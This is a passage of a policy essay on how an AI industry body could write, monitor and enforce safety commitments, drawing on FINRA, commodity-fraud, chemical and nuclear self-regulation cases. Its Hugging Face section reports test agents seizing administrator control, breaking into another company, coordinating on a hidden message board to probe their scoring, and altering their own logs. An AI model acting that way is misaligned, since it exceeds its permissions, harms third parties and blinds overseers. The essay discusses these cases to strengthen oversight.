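The commitments' scope was also flawed. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful than the industry's existing frontier, which included GPT-4, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could have released a series of powerful models without the commitments applying to any of them. The September 2023 version instead compared each new model with the company's own best. It was still unclear when the commitments would end. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies intended them to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force,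 and nobody had the job of deciding when that had happened.

### Anthropic rewrites its own policy

The best-known voluntary commitment in AI, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, was much better drafted. Anthropic published it in September 2023, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. If a model reached a given level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place or stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind.

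On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contains this promise. The company explained its reasons at length, and they deserve fair consideration because any enforcer of such a promise would face the same difficulties.

The main reason for the change was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to apply. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, yet the tests do not show that the risk is high.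 The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Finally, some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible". It says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but chose not to because that would have undermined the policy's intent.

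Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and published reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It has also made commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The LessWrong version of that post includes a reaction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI laboratories, who wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the change, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could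 always revise the policy, and had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He grants that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself irrevocably. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post pointed to an earlier essay that described such commitments as promises to delay development "if needed", and thought it would be odd to take that as meaning only if rivals delayed too.

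Karnofsky is probably right about the text, and this is a problem with the policy. It said who had to act, what would trigger the duty and what they had to do, but Anthropic wrote the tests, judged the results and could amend the policy. By July 2026 it had reached version 3.4. The company could therefore withdraw its promise to pause before it fell due, even if others had relied on it. There was no tribunal to decide whether the warning in the policy covered what Anthropic did, so the dispute became one about the company's character.

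Anthropic's reasons matter for SAFA in two ways. Its problem with competitors supports a common rule, since a company that will keep a promise if its rivals keep theirs needs someone to tell it whether they are doing so. Anthropic more or less agrees, writing that third parties would ideally decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether the case is good enough, and that independent bodies might do this through voluntary mechanisms in the meantime. But a common rule would not make the ambiguous tests clearer. An enforcer that had to prove a model "dangerous" would have the same difficulty Anthropic did. It would do better with duties whose performance anyone can observe, such as delivering a model and waiting.

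### From "up to 30 days" to a rule

Hassabis proposed that laboratories share their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Similarly, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), Executive Order 14409 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release.

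Read literally, "up to 30 days" is a maximum. It protects companies against long delays but guarantees reviewers no minimum time, so a company that hands over its model an hour before the launch has complied.

The government's framework may be more exact. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), it was meant to help settle which models are covered and to set the terms of access, including confidentiality and intellectual property protection. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released it, so outsiders cannot check anyone's conduct against it.

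To turn the phrase into a rule, a drafter would have to make it "at least 30 days" and then settle four things.

Hassabis's benchmark thresholds are a reasonable start for deciding which models a commitment covers, but the body cannot test a model it does not yet have. Each member would have to run the benchmarks on its new models and file the scores. The rule also needs to distinguish a new model from an update to an old one, because members could otherwise avoid it by calling every new model an update.

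The review period should start when the body confirms that it can test the final version. If it started when the company sent a notice, the company could send one on day 1 and not provide working access until day 25. The body also needs a deadline for confirming access, because rivals would be running it and could otherwise hold up a competitor's launch by leaving the delivery unopened. Swapping in a stronger model partway through must restart the period, but tightening a safeguard should not, or companies would have a reason to leave known flaws alone until the review ended.

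A drafter has to decide whether a commitment covers internal use. A rule that applies only at public release can come too late, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. But requiring a review before any internal use would be unworkable, because a developer has to run a model to test it. Anthropic's risk reports take a middle course, covering internal models that the company judges to pose significant extra risk and, at a minimum, any that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The minimum is more useful for drafting because it depends less on the company's own opinion, though "large-scale" would still need a numerical threshold.

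A dated receipt from the industry body proves when it got access to a model, and a digital fingerprint of the model's files, taken at the same moment, identifies that model. Companies often compress a model before selling it, which changes the fingerprint, so the receipt should list the compressed versions too.

Put together, the rule might read like this:

> A member may not release a covered model until 30 full days after the body has issued a receipt for it. A model is covered if any version of it scores above the threshold on any benchmark that the body has published by the day of delivery. An updated model needs a new receipt if it beats the reviewed version by more than a stated margin. Release means giving access to anyone outside the company except contracted testers and government agencies, and it includes using the model inside the company for autonomous research above a stated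 scale. The body issues the receipt within two working days of gaining access to the final model, and records the fingerprint of every version that the member intends to release. A member may release earlier only if the body ends its review early or a government agency orders the release, in either case in writing. Only the body may amend this rule, and no amendment applies to a model that a member has already delivered.

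The last clause is there because of what happened to Anthropic's pause. The rule forces a company to wait but not to act on what the reviewers find. A company could receive a damning report on day 29, release the model two days later and still comply. Requiring the model to pass, as Hassabis would eventually do, would prevent this but bring back the argument over what the tests show.

### Company A

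Suppose an industry body has adopted this rule and Company A, one of its members, has a new model ready. On 2 March the company gives the body access and gets a receipt, so it may not release the model before 1 April. A rival launches a comparable product the following week. On 14 March, day 12 of the review, Company A opens its model to paying customers.

The company has several excuses. It calls the launch a limited preview because only 500 businesses have access. It describes the model as an update of one the body reviewed in the autumn, and it has already fixed everything the testers have raised so far.

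If Company A had merely promised to share its models up to 30 days before release, sharing this one 12 days before would have kept the promise. Under the written rule, none of its excuses is valid. The 500 businesses are outsiders, not contracted testers. The scores the company filed put the model above the threshold and well beyond the margin for an update. Fixing the early findings is not a listed exception. Company A released the model 18 days too soon, and the body can show it with a receipt and a launch announcement. The only open question is whether the model on sale is the one the body received. If it is not, the breach is worse, because nobody outside the company has reviewed that version.

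## Finding out whether members comply

Company A advertised its early launch, so nobody has to investigate it. More serious breaches are likely to happen out of public view. An industry body will learn of them only if the company admits them, an examiner or software detects them, or a customer, employee or outside auditor reports them. American finance relies on all of these methods, and its worst failures show how dishonest members evade them.

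### How FINRA finds breaches

Much of what FINRA knows about its members comes from the firms. They file regular financial reports, which software checks for irregular figures, and submit a form whenever a broker joins or leaves. FINRA processed 1.65 million registrations, departures and amendments in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It has also started a pilot programme that lets firms report and fix their own problems, according to Quadrant Regulatory's *FINRA Enforcement Trends 2025 Sanctions Study*.

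FINRA also sends examiners on routine visits. It conducted 970 of these examinations in 2025 and oversaw about 3,200 firms, so at least two-thirds of them had none. The visits are good for checking that a firm has enough capital and keeps proper records. But after the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, FINRA (2009) reviewed its own work and concluded that routine examinations are a poor way to uncover a complex fraud. One example was Cohmad, a small brokerage that Madoff partly owned and that brought investors to him. Cohmad reported that 95 percent of its revenue was "brokerage fees". Most of its income came from Madoff's firm, often in identical amounts each month, whereas fees on real trades would vary. In 2006 an examiner asked about the fees in an interview but never requested the records behind them.

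Most of FINRA's inquiries start from a lead. In 2025 it had more than 6,500 "for cause" examinations or investigations, nearly seven for every routine visit. FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* lists their triggers: investors' complaints, whistleblowers' tips, market surveillance alerts, firms' dismissals of brokers for misconduct, arbitration cases and referrals from other regulators. In 2008, with about 4,900 member firms, FINRA also conducted over 6,500 for-cause examinations, but it was then making more than 2,100 routine visits a year. Routine visits have since fallen by more than half while the work on leads has held steady, roughly as the 2009 review recommended.

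Investors sent FINRA about 15,000 complaints in 2025. These are useful because investors have money at stake and no reason to protect the firm, but investors can only complain about losses they notice.

Automatic surveillance doesn't have that weakness. In 2025, FINRA's computers checked an average of 884.9 billion market events a day, such as orders and trades, for signs of manipulation and other misconduct. According to FINRA's *Key Statistics*, the daily average in 2020 was 315.4 billion. FINRA passed 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or the police in 2025. Surveillance still depends on members to supply accurate data. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that FINRA fined Goldman Sachs $1.4 million for misreporting 36.6 billion order events to the Consolidated Audit Trail, the central record of American share and options trading. But a trade has a buyer, a seller and usually an exchange,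 so if a firm falsified its own record, it wouldn't match somebody else's.

All this cost FINRA $1.7 billion in 2025, including its contract work for stock exchanges. That is about $540,000 per member firm, close to what the Frontier Model Forum collects per member, though a typical brokerage is far smaller than Google.

### Peregrine's forged bank statements

The futures industry has a self-regulatory organisation, the National Futures Association (NFA), which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises. In 2012 an NFA member, the Iowa broker Peregrine Financial Group, claimed to hold well over $200 million of customers' money at U.S. Bank. The account contained about $5 million, according to Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds*.

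The NFA's auditors sensibly wrote to the bank to confirm Peregrine's balance instead of relying on the firm's word. But Peregrine's founder, Russell Wasendorf, intercepted the letters, forged the bank's replies and sent them to the NFA (farmdoc daily, 2016). The auditors mistook his forgeries for evidence from outside the firm.

The NFA received the true figure once, during a May 2011 audit, when a U.S. Bank employee sent a confirmation showing about $7 million. It then received a "corrected" copy with the figure Peregrine wanted. The junior auditor accepted the copy without asking why a bank would make a mistake of that size, and the supervisor in the field never compared the first figure with Peregrine's own papers.

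These details come from an independent review that the NFA commissioned from Berkeley Research Group, which examined 190,000 documents and interviewed 32 people. The NFA's leaders stressed the findings that the audits were broadly competent, that the forgeries were convincing, and that no customer or whistleblower had ever complained. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), an angry post on a broker's blog, quotes the more critical findings. Of the 23 people who had audited Peregrine since 1995, 18 were fresh out of college. Peregrine's compliance director intimidated them. One interviewee called the audits "essentially a paper exercise". Nobody senior followed up on the fact that Wasendorf had put more than $69 million of his own money into a firm that kept losing money.

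Other checks failed for the same reason as the letters. Wasendorf also sent forged bank confirmations to the firm's outside accountant, whose audits did not meet professional standards, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 6675-13*. In January 2012, after the collapse of MF Global, the CFTC led a review of 70 futures brokers, including Peregrine, and announced that customers' money was in order. InvestmentNews' *Peregrine's fraud went undetected in two U.S. agency reviews* reports that the reviewers used the brokers' own records and did not confirm the balances independently. So government supervisors, like industry bodies, can make this mistake.

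The fraud ended because the NFA changed how it confirmed balances. In July 2012, Peregrine collapsed within days of the NFA starting to use an electronic service that connected it directly to the banks. The NFA's chairman gave his organisation the credit. But an NFA director told the investigators that Bank of America had refused, some time after 2008, to go on answering paper requests, so the NFA had adopted the method at least partly because a bank insisted. The National Futures Association (2013) accepted all 21 of the review's recommendations, including that its auditors be more sceptical. Scepticism would have helped in 2011, but in most other years the forgery was perfect, and only direct confirmation from the bank would have exposed it.

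### Five warnings about Stanford

The Stanford case went wrong differently, because the regulator did receive independent evidence. Allen Stanford's Houston brokerage sold certificates of deposit issued by his own bank in Antigua. Such certificates are normally safe bank savings products, but Stanford's paid improbably high returns. Between 2003 and 2005 the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, received credible warnings from at least five sources that the certificates might be a fraud.

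One was an anonymous letter from a self-described insider in September 2003, which called the business a "massive Ponzi scheme". An analyst in Washington had learned in training that certificates of deposit are generally not securities, so he concluded that the NASD had no jurisdiction, sent the letter to the SEC and closed the file. The database showed staff in the Dallas office, who were responsible for the firm, only that somebody had found no jurisdiction. They first read the letter in May 2009, after newspapers had mentioned it.

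The most detailed warning came in July 2005, when the SEC's Fort Worth office sent the Dallas office a five-page letter. It explained why the bank's stated investments could not have produced its returns, and noted that customers already held about $1.5 billion of the certificates. The lead examiner on that year's routine visit was also suspicious, because Stanford's bank paid the brokerage 3 percent of every deposit every year, when the usual referral fee was at most $50. But he took the letter to mean that the SEC had taken over the case, and stopped pursuing it.

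The Dallas office opened a second examination because of the letter, but it stalled over whether the certificates were legally securities. An examiner who was not a lawyer researched the question with a paralegal, and their account of bank regulation in Antigua relied largely on what Stanford's lawyers had written. The staff then asked headquarters, where a lawyer discussed the question by phone for about five minutes without knowing that the certificates came from an offshore bank or that $1.5 billion was at stake. Stanford's firm paid a $10,000 fine over its advertising. The next routine examination, in 2007, left out the certificates because the previous one had already covered them.

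FINRA could have acted without settling whether the certificates were securities, because what is now Rule 2010 applied either way. But the Dallas director wrongly believed that FINRA could use that rule only alongside another. FINRA began investigating the certificates as a fraud in January 2008. The SEC shut the scheme down in February 2009, when investors had about $7.2 billion in it.

The 2009 review attributes the failure in the Stanford case more to the system than to the people. No staff member knew of all the warnings, because no database brought them together, and no rule required staff to report a billion-dollar allegation to their superiors. When evidence from outsiders conflicted with the firm's account, the examiners mostly went back to the firm. They asked for its research into the bank and got the bank's annual report, and there is no sign that they formally demanded a list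 of the investments behind the certificates.

The review recommended that FINRA end its "virtual total reliance on data provided by member firms" and check that data with banks, auditors and other third parties. Madoff had simply told FINRA that he had no customer accounts. The SEC (2009) found a similar fault in its own examinations of Madoff. Obtaining trading data from an independent source would probably have exposed his invented trades.

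### What an AI examiner would need

A brokerage keeps its customers' cash at an outside bank, so an examiner can confirm the balance with the bank. Almost all the evidence of whether an AI company kept a safety commitment is on the company's own computers. Peregrine's auditors needed a more reliable way to contact the bank, but an AI examiner may have no outside source to contact and will need direct access to the company's systems.

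The examiner first needs access to the model, both in the version the company plans to sell and in one with its safeguards switched off, because a safeguard that blocks an answer also hides whether the model could produce it. Next, the examiner needs the company's internal test results, including raw records and abandoned runs. A summary written by the company isn't enough, because the company could falsify it, as Wasendorf falsified bank statements. Deployment logs would show which version went live, when and for whom, including inside the company. The examiner also has to be able to interview the people who ran the tests and the people who read the results, without a manager in the room.

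Evaluators now get a fraction of this access. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes companies granting it at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. An evaluator who annoys a company may not be invited to look at the next model. The article also notes that, while a bank auditor can check whether an account holds $5 million or $200 million, there is no settled science for measuring what a frontier model can do, and a result may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model.

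Some evidence is available from outside the company being checked. Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, and victims of misuse can complain. Many AI companies rent computers from cloud providers, whose records could show that a large job ran on a given date, though not what it produced. But the biggest providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, compete with their customers and would sit beside them in an industry body. Google also runs its own data centres, so no outside provider has such records of its jobs.

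### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a test of these channels. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had two early alerts about its agents' behaviour in security tests. On 27 June, staff traced unusual activity to a test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after a second alert, they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of one of the company's internal systems, and took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July.

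Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made a public statement on 21 July.

OpenAI had all the logs but found out after the victim did. There is no sign that it hid anything once it knew, but a body that relied on self-reporting would not have heard about the attack until a week after it ended. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. As in Dallas, the people who saw the first signs and the people with the authority to act on them did not have the same information.

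OpenAI investigated the incident and brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. It also invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety research group, to examine the agents' behavior. On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scoring them.

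The access was generous by current standards. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, three times as long as the two sides had first planned, and spoke in some depth with nine of its staff. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 records that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers noted that this left gaps, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 records, selected by a much simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. To check whether the records were complete, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to an agent in their data. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This was a proper completeness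 check, which FINRA's examiners did not make at Cohmad, but both sets of records still came from OpenAI.

The limits matter more for an enforcer. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about a period that OpenAI defined, 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, or the quality of its investigation and planned repairs. An industry body deciding whether a member had broken a commitment would have started with several of those. The researchers also could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and wait for it.

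OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a description of the terms. The researchers state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An examiner with a right of entry would not have this concern.

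Two of their findings have no parallel in finance. First, the records were so long that the researchers had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They saw no sign that the model had misled them but could not rule it out. Second, some of the agents under investigation had practised falsifying their own logs. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7 percent of the records, all of them small and easy to spot. Wasendorf forged his bank statements himself, but an AI company could hand over its logs in good faith without knowing that its own model had changed them. An examiner would therefore want a copy kept on a system that the model cannot reach.

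No industry body has a recorded role in any of this. OpenAI names CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research as the outside organizations it worked with. It may have warned the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, but their exchanges are confidential. Plans for SAFA had not yet been reported. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically, and ideally to let independent researchers investigate the most serious. An industry body could reasonably run that system, and would be better placed than METR to insist on it.

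### The argument over auditors

The Joint Commitment relies instead on outside auditors. Desai's complaint that the accord doesn't say who qualifies has support from Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Sullivan calls for rules on auditors like himself, partly to protect those who do the job properly from cheaper rivals who don't. Like Desai, Sullivan would gain from such rules, but Peregrine's accountant is a good reason to want them. The CFTC could fault that accountant's work because it fell short of professional auditing standards. The Joint Commitment has no equivalent standards for judging an auditor's work.

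The skills needed to check compliance are also split between different kinds of organisation. Firms like Sullivan's know how to check that a control exists and that staff follow it. METR knows how to recognise a misbehaving model, but its policy is to take no payment for its assessments, so it would not fit easily into a market where companies hire and pay their auditors. Auditors who are paid this way will want to keep their clients.

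The accord does not require audit findings to be published, so an auditor can give them only to the company and its board committee. If SAFA ends up setting the qualifications for auditors, it could attach conditions that place little burden on the companies. It could require auditors to see raw test records instead of summaries, report any breach they find to SAFA as well as to the client, and publish a short statement on whether they received everything they asked for. METR's note about redactions does something close to the last of these in a single sentence, without revealing any secrets.

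### Company A's missing test

The body already has proof of the early release, but it still has to find out whether the model Company A is selling is the one it received. It can open an ordinary customer account and ask both versions the same questions. Matching answers would not prove the two are identical, since safeguards and settings affect what a model writes, but a marked difference in ability would justify inspecting the company's servers.

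Now suppose the body's rules also require members to hand over the results of their own safety tests, and that in February Company A's biology team found that the model gave alarmingly good help with growing a dangerous virus. A manager decided the test was badly designed, and the company left the result out of the file.

Most ways of finding breaches fail here. Company A will not report itself, and the manager may sincerely believe there is nothing to report. Customers cannot complain about a test they have never heard of. The body's own testers might find the same ability, but that would not show that the company knew about it. A routine examiner who asks for "all test results" will get the folder the company prepared, just as the examiner at Cohmad got an explanation of the fees.

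An examiner who could search the company's testing system would do better, because the February run would have left a record there. The body could also make members register each safety test in certain categories before running it, as medical journals expect of clinical trials. A registered test without a result would stand out, much as a missing trade does in FINRA's data. Company A could still run the test without registering it, but that would be a deliberate breach and harder to pass off as a disagreement over method.

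The remaining possible source is the biology team, where several people know that the test took place and at least one may think that the manager was wrong. Peregrine never had a whistleblower, while Stanford had several whose tips the NASD mislaid. After those frauds, FINRA set up an office where senior staff assess tips as they come in. SAFA's planners have given it four jobs, none of which includes taking reports from members' employees.

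## Penalising breaches and keeping members from leaving

Suppose the industry body fines Company A $50 million for releasing its model 18 days early. The company can pay, or it can resign and pay nothing. It will pay only if resigning would cost it more than $50 million. The cost of leaving therefore limits every penalty the body can impose, and a bigger fine would only make the company more likely to resign.

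The consequences of leaving an industry body vary greatly between industries. A US brokerage cannot leave FINRA and stay in business, because the law requires membership. A nuclear operator could in theory leave its industry's institute, but it would have trouble insuring its plants. A chemical company or a social media platform can usually leave its industry's scheme and carry on much as before.

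### FINRA's penalties

FINRA's *8310. Sanctions for Violation of the Rules* sets out the penalties FINRA can impose on a firm or an individual broker. The mildest is a censure, which is a formal reprimand. FINRA can also impose a fine, order someone to stop a practice, or suspend a firm or broker for a fixed time or until they do something it requires. The most severe penalties are expelling a firm and barring a person from working for any member. FINRA can use the same penalties against anyone who ignores its orders, so a firm that refuses to pay a fine risks expulsion.

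FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, and ordered $3.4 million in disgorgement (giving up the profits of misconduct). It also ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers. FINRA's published yearly figures show that 2025 was fairly typical, except that FINRA expelled only one firm.

| Year | Fines and disgorgement | Firms suspended | Firms expelled | People suspended | People barred |
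|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $60.7m | 2 | 2 | 375 | 246 |
| 2021 | $97.9m | 3 | 1 | 386 | 269 |
| 2022 | $64.4m | 3 | 7 | 328 | 227 |
| 2023 | $103.2m | 4 | 5 | 257 | 178 |
| 2024 | $75.6m | 4 | 4 | 354 | 182 |
| 2025 | $77.6m | 4 | 1 | 235 | 187 |

FINRA's 2025 fines were tiny relative to its members' revenue. InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* puts their combined annual revenue at $776.8 billion, so the fines came to about one cent per $100. One $26 million fine on the trading app Robinhood made up a third of the total, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. That year, FINRA also gave its members $150 million in fee rebates, about twice what it fined them.

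Brokers mostly obey anyway, and the most likely reason is that federal law backs the fines with a membership requirement. *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires a brokerage to register with the SEC, and the registration takes effect only once the firm joins a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. Firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to are exempt, but the exchange polices them. The SEC can grant other exemptions. For everyone else, trading without membership is illegal, so expulsion ends the business, although a 2024 court ruling limits how quickly FINRA can expel a firm. A firm may withdraw its registration on terms the SEC sets, but it must then stop trading. FINRA's by-laws also delay a resignation while a case against the firm is pending, and allow FINRA to bring charges for two years after a firm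 has left.

NASD membership was optional until Congress made it compulsory in 1983. The Maloney Act of 1938 let members deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that stayed out had to trade at the prices the public paid. This earlier arrangement is closer to what SAFA could attempt, but it too needed an act of Congress, because competitors who agree not to deal with an outsider risk breaking antitrust law.

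Advocates of a FINRA for AI understand this. Thomas (2026), who proposed the idea in April, recounts that Google took up the structure in June under the name "FARO". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes Thomas's list of the model's key features, which begins with mandatory membership. SAFA's planners have kept the comparison with FINRA but have not said how they would replace mandatory membership.

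Even with the law behind it, FINRA may find it easier to punish small firms. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports a law firm's finding that in 2025 formal actions against firms with 150 or fewer brokers rose 27 percent to 103, while those against firms with 500 or more fell by over 30 percent. Small firms have long complained that FINRA picks on them because they cannot afford to fight. FINRA disputes the law firm's longer-run figures, and the law firm concedes that there may be legitimate reasons for the rise. But the worry applies more strongly to AI. FINRA could expel its largest member and still have some 3,200 others. If SAFA expelled one of its three founders, it would lose much of its claim to speak for the industry and probably a good part of its budget, and Company A would know that.

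### Fired advisers who find new jobs

FINRA punishes people far more often than firms. In the six years in the table, it barred nearly 1,300 people and expelled 20 firms. A bar applies at every member firm, which matters because an employer's own discipline doesn't follow a broker to a new firm.

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) traced the careers of all of the roughly 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. FINRA's public database sorts negative entries on advisers' records into 23 categories. The researchers counted six as misconduct, including criminal convictions, final rulings by regulators, and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award. By that measure, 7.28 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct.

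Among currently registered advisers with a misconduct record, 27 percent had two or more offences, whereas chance alone would produce about 2 percent. In the 2019 journal version, Egan and colleagues put the share at roughly a third. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new offence, and the difference remained when the researchers compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year.

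Employers were quite strict about misconduct. Almost half of the advisers who committed it had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19 percent of those who had not. But 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, usually at less desirable firms that paid less and already employed more people with misconduct records. Those firms were also less likely to fire anyone for a new offence.

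The study does not show how well FINRA's bars work, because a barred adviser cannot be among those rehired. Only about one in six of the misconduct disclosures came from a regulator's action, and a firm may settle a complaint just to avoid legal fees, so some people with records may have done little wrong. Still, bars are far rarer than new misconduct records. At the study's rate of 0.6 percent a year, about 3,800 of today's 630,000 brokers would acquire a new record annually, while FINRA barred 187 people in 2025.

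An AI body could not bar people from the industry, because nobody needs a licence to work at an AI company. If Company A fired the manager who dismissed the alarming virus test, a competitor could hire that manager the next week. If SAFA's members agreed not to hire people it had disciplined, they would be making the kind of pact between employers that antitrust authorities prosecute.

### What chemical companies did without a threat

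The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no fines and hardly any threat of expulsion. A board member of the trade association that ran it described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but these mostly governed what a company set up and left the results to the company. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress each year and sent in a form signed by the chief executive. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote about the programme.

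King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry. They scored each plant by how far above or below that level it was, and tracked how members' and non-members' scores changed.

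Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and members did not cut pollution faster than non-members. Members improved more slowly in one of King and Lenox's two statistical models, and there was no significant difference in the other, which adjusts for fixed differences between firms. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen", because all members look equally responsible from outside and poor performers gain the most from that.

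The companies that joined may have been those that found it hardest to cut pollution, and they might have done even worse without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account for this, and for weaknesses in the earlier production data, using 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. Local pressure on a company's New Jersey plant, for instance, might persuade the company to join, bringing its Louisiana plant into the programme without directly changing that plant's emissions. They again found no reduction from membership on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, rose by 7 to 9 percent compared with similar non-members. Plants in general were cutting theirs by about 6 percent a year, so joining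 offset roughly a year of those cuts.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Neither study's data run late enough to test those changes. The findings are still relevant to SAFA, which reportedly has no stated penalties. A body like that might attract the companies that most need to protect their reputations.

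### Why nuclear operators listen to one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine an operator or close a plant either, but it is the usual example of voluntary self-regulation that works. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant every couple of years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at their meetings. King and Lenox note of trade associations generally that ranking a poor performer in front of other chief executives is embarrassing even in private. According to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the operators deliberately gave INPO "ample authority to bring pressure for change on individual members".

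Members face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one plant costs more than the owner's insurance covers, every other operator has to contribute, so operators have a direct financial reason to care how other plants are run. The commentator Jack Devanney writes that a US plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney admires INPO and despises the NRC, so his comparison of the two needs some caution, but the utilities' own mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, does take INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. A bad grade therefore costs an operator money, and resigning could leave it without affordable cover.

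The last part of the arrangement is the NRC, which can shut a plant down. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice chosen to disclose its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Such disclosures are rare, but an operator that ignores INPO knows that it could make another.

It is harder to say how much of the industry's improvement INPO caused. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) gives INPO's own view, that the utilities' staff deserve most of the credit. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobby group, NEI, credits both INPO and a strong NRC. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when almost every firm in an industry joins a scheme at once, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with. INPO,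 the best-regarded case of voluntary self-regulation, therefore cannot be tested as thoroughly as Responsible Care.

INPO may also be losing some of its influence. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported in April that several nuclear startups were balking at joining. Operators founded INPO just after an accident at one company had threatened all of them. The startups have had no such experience, though their plants will share the industry's reputation.

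### Platforms that stay out

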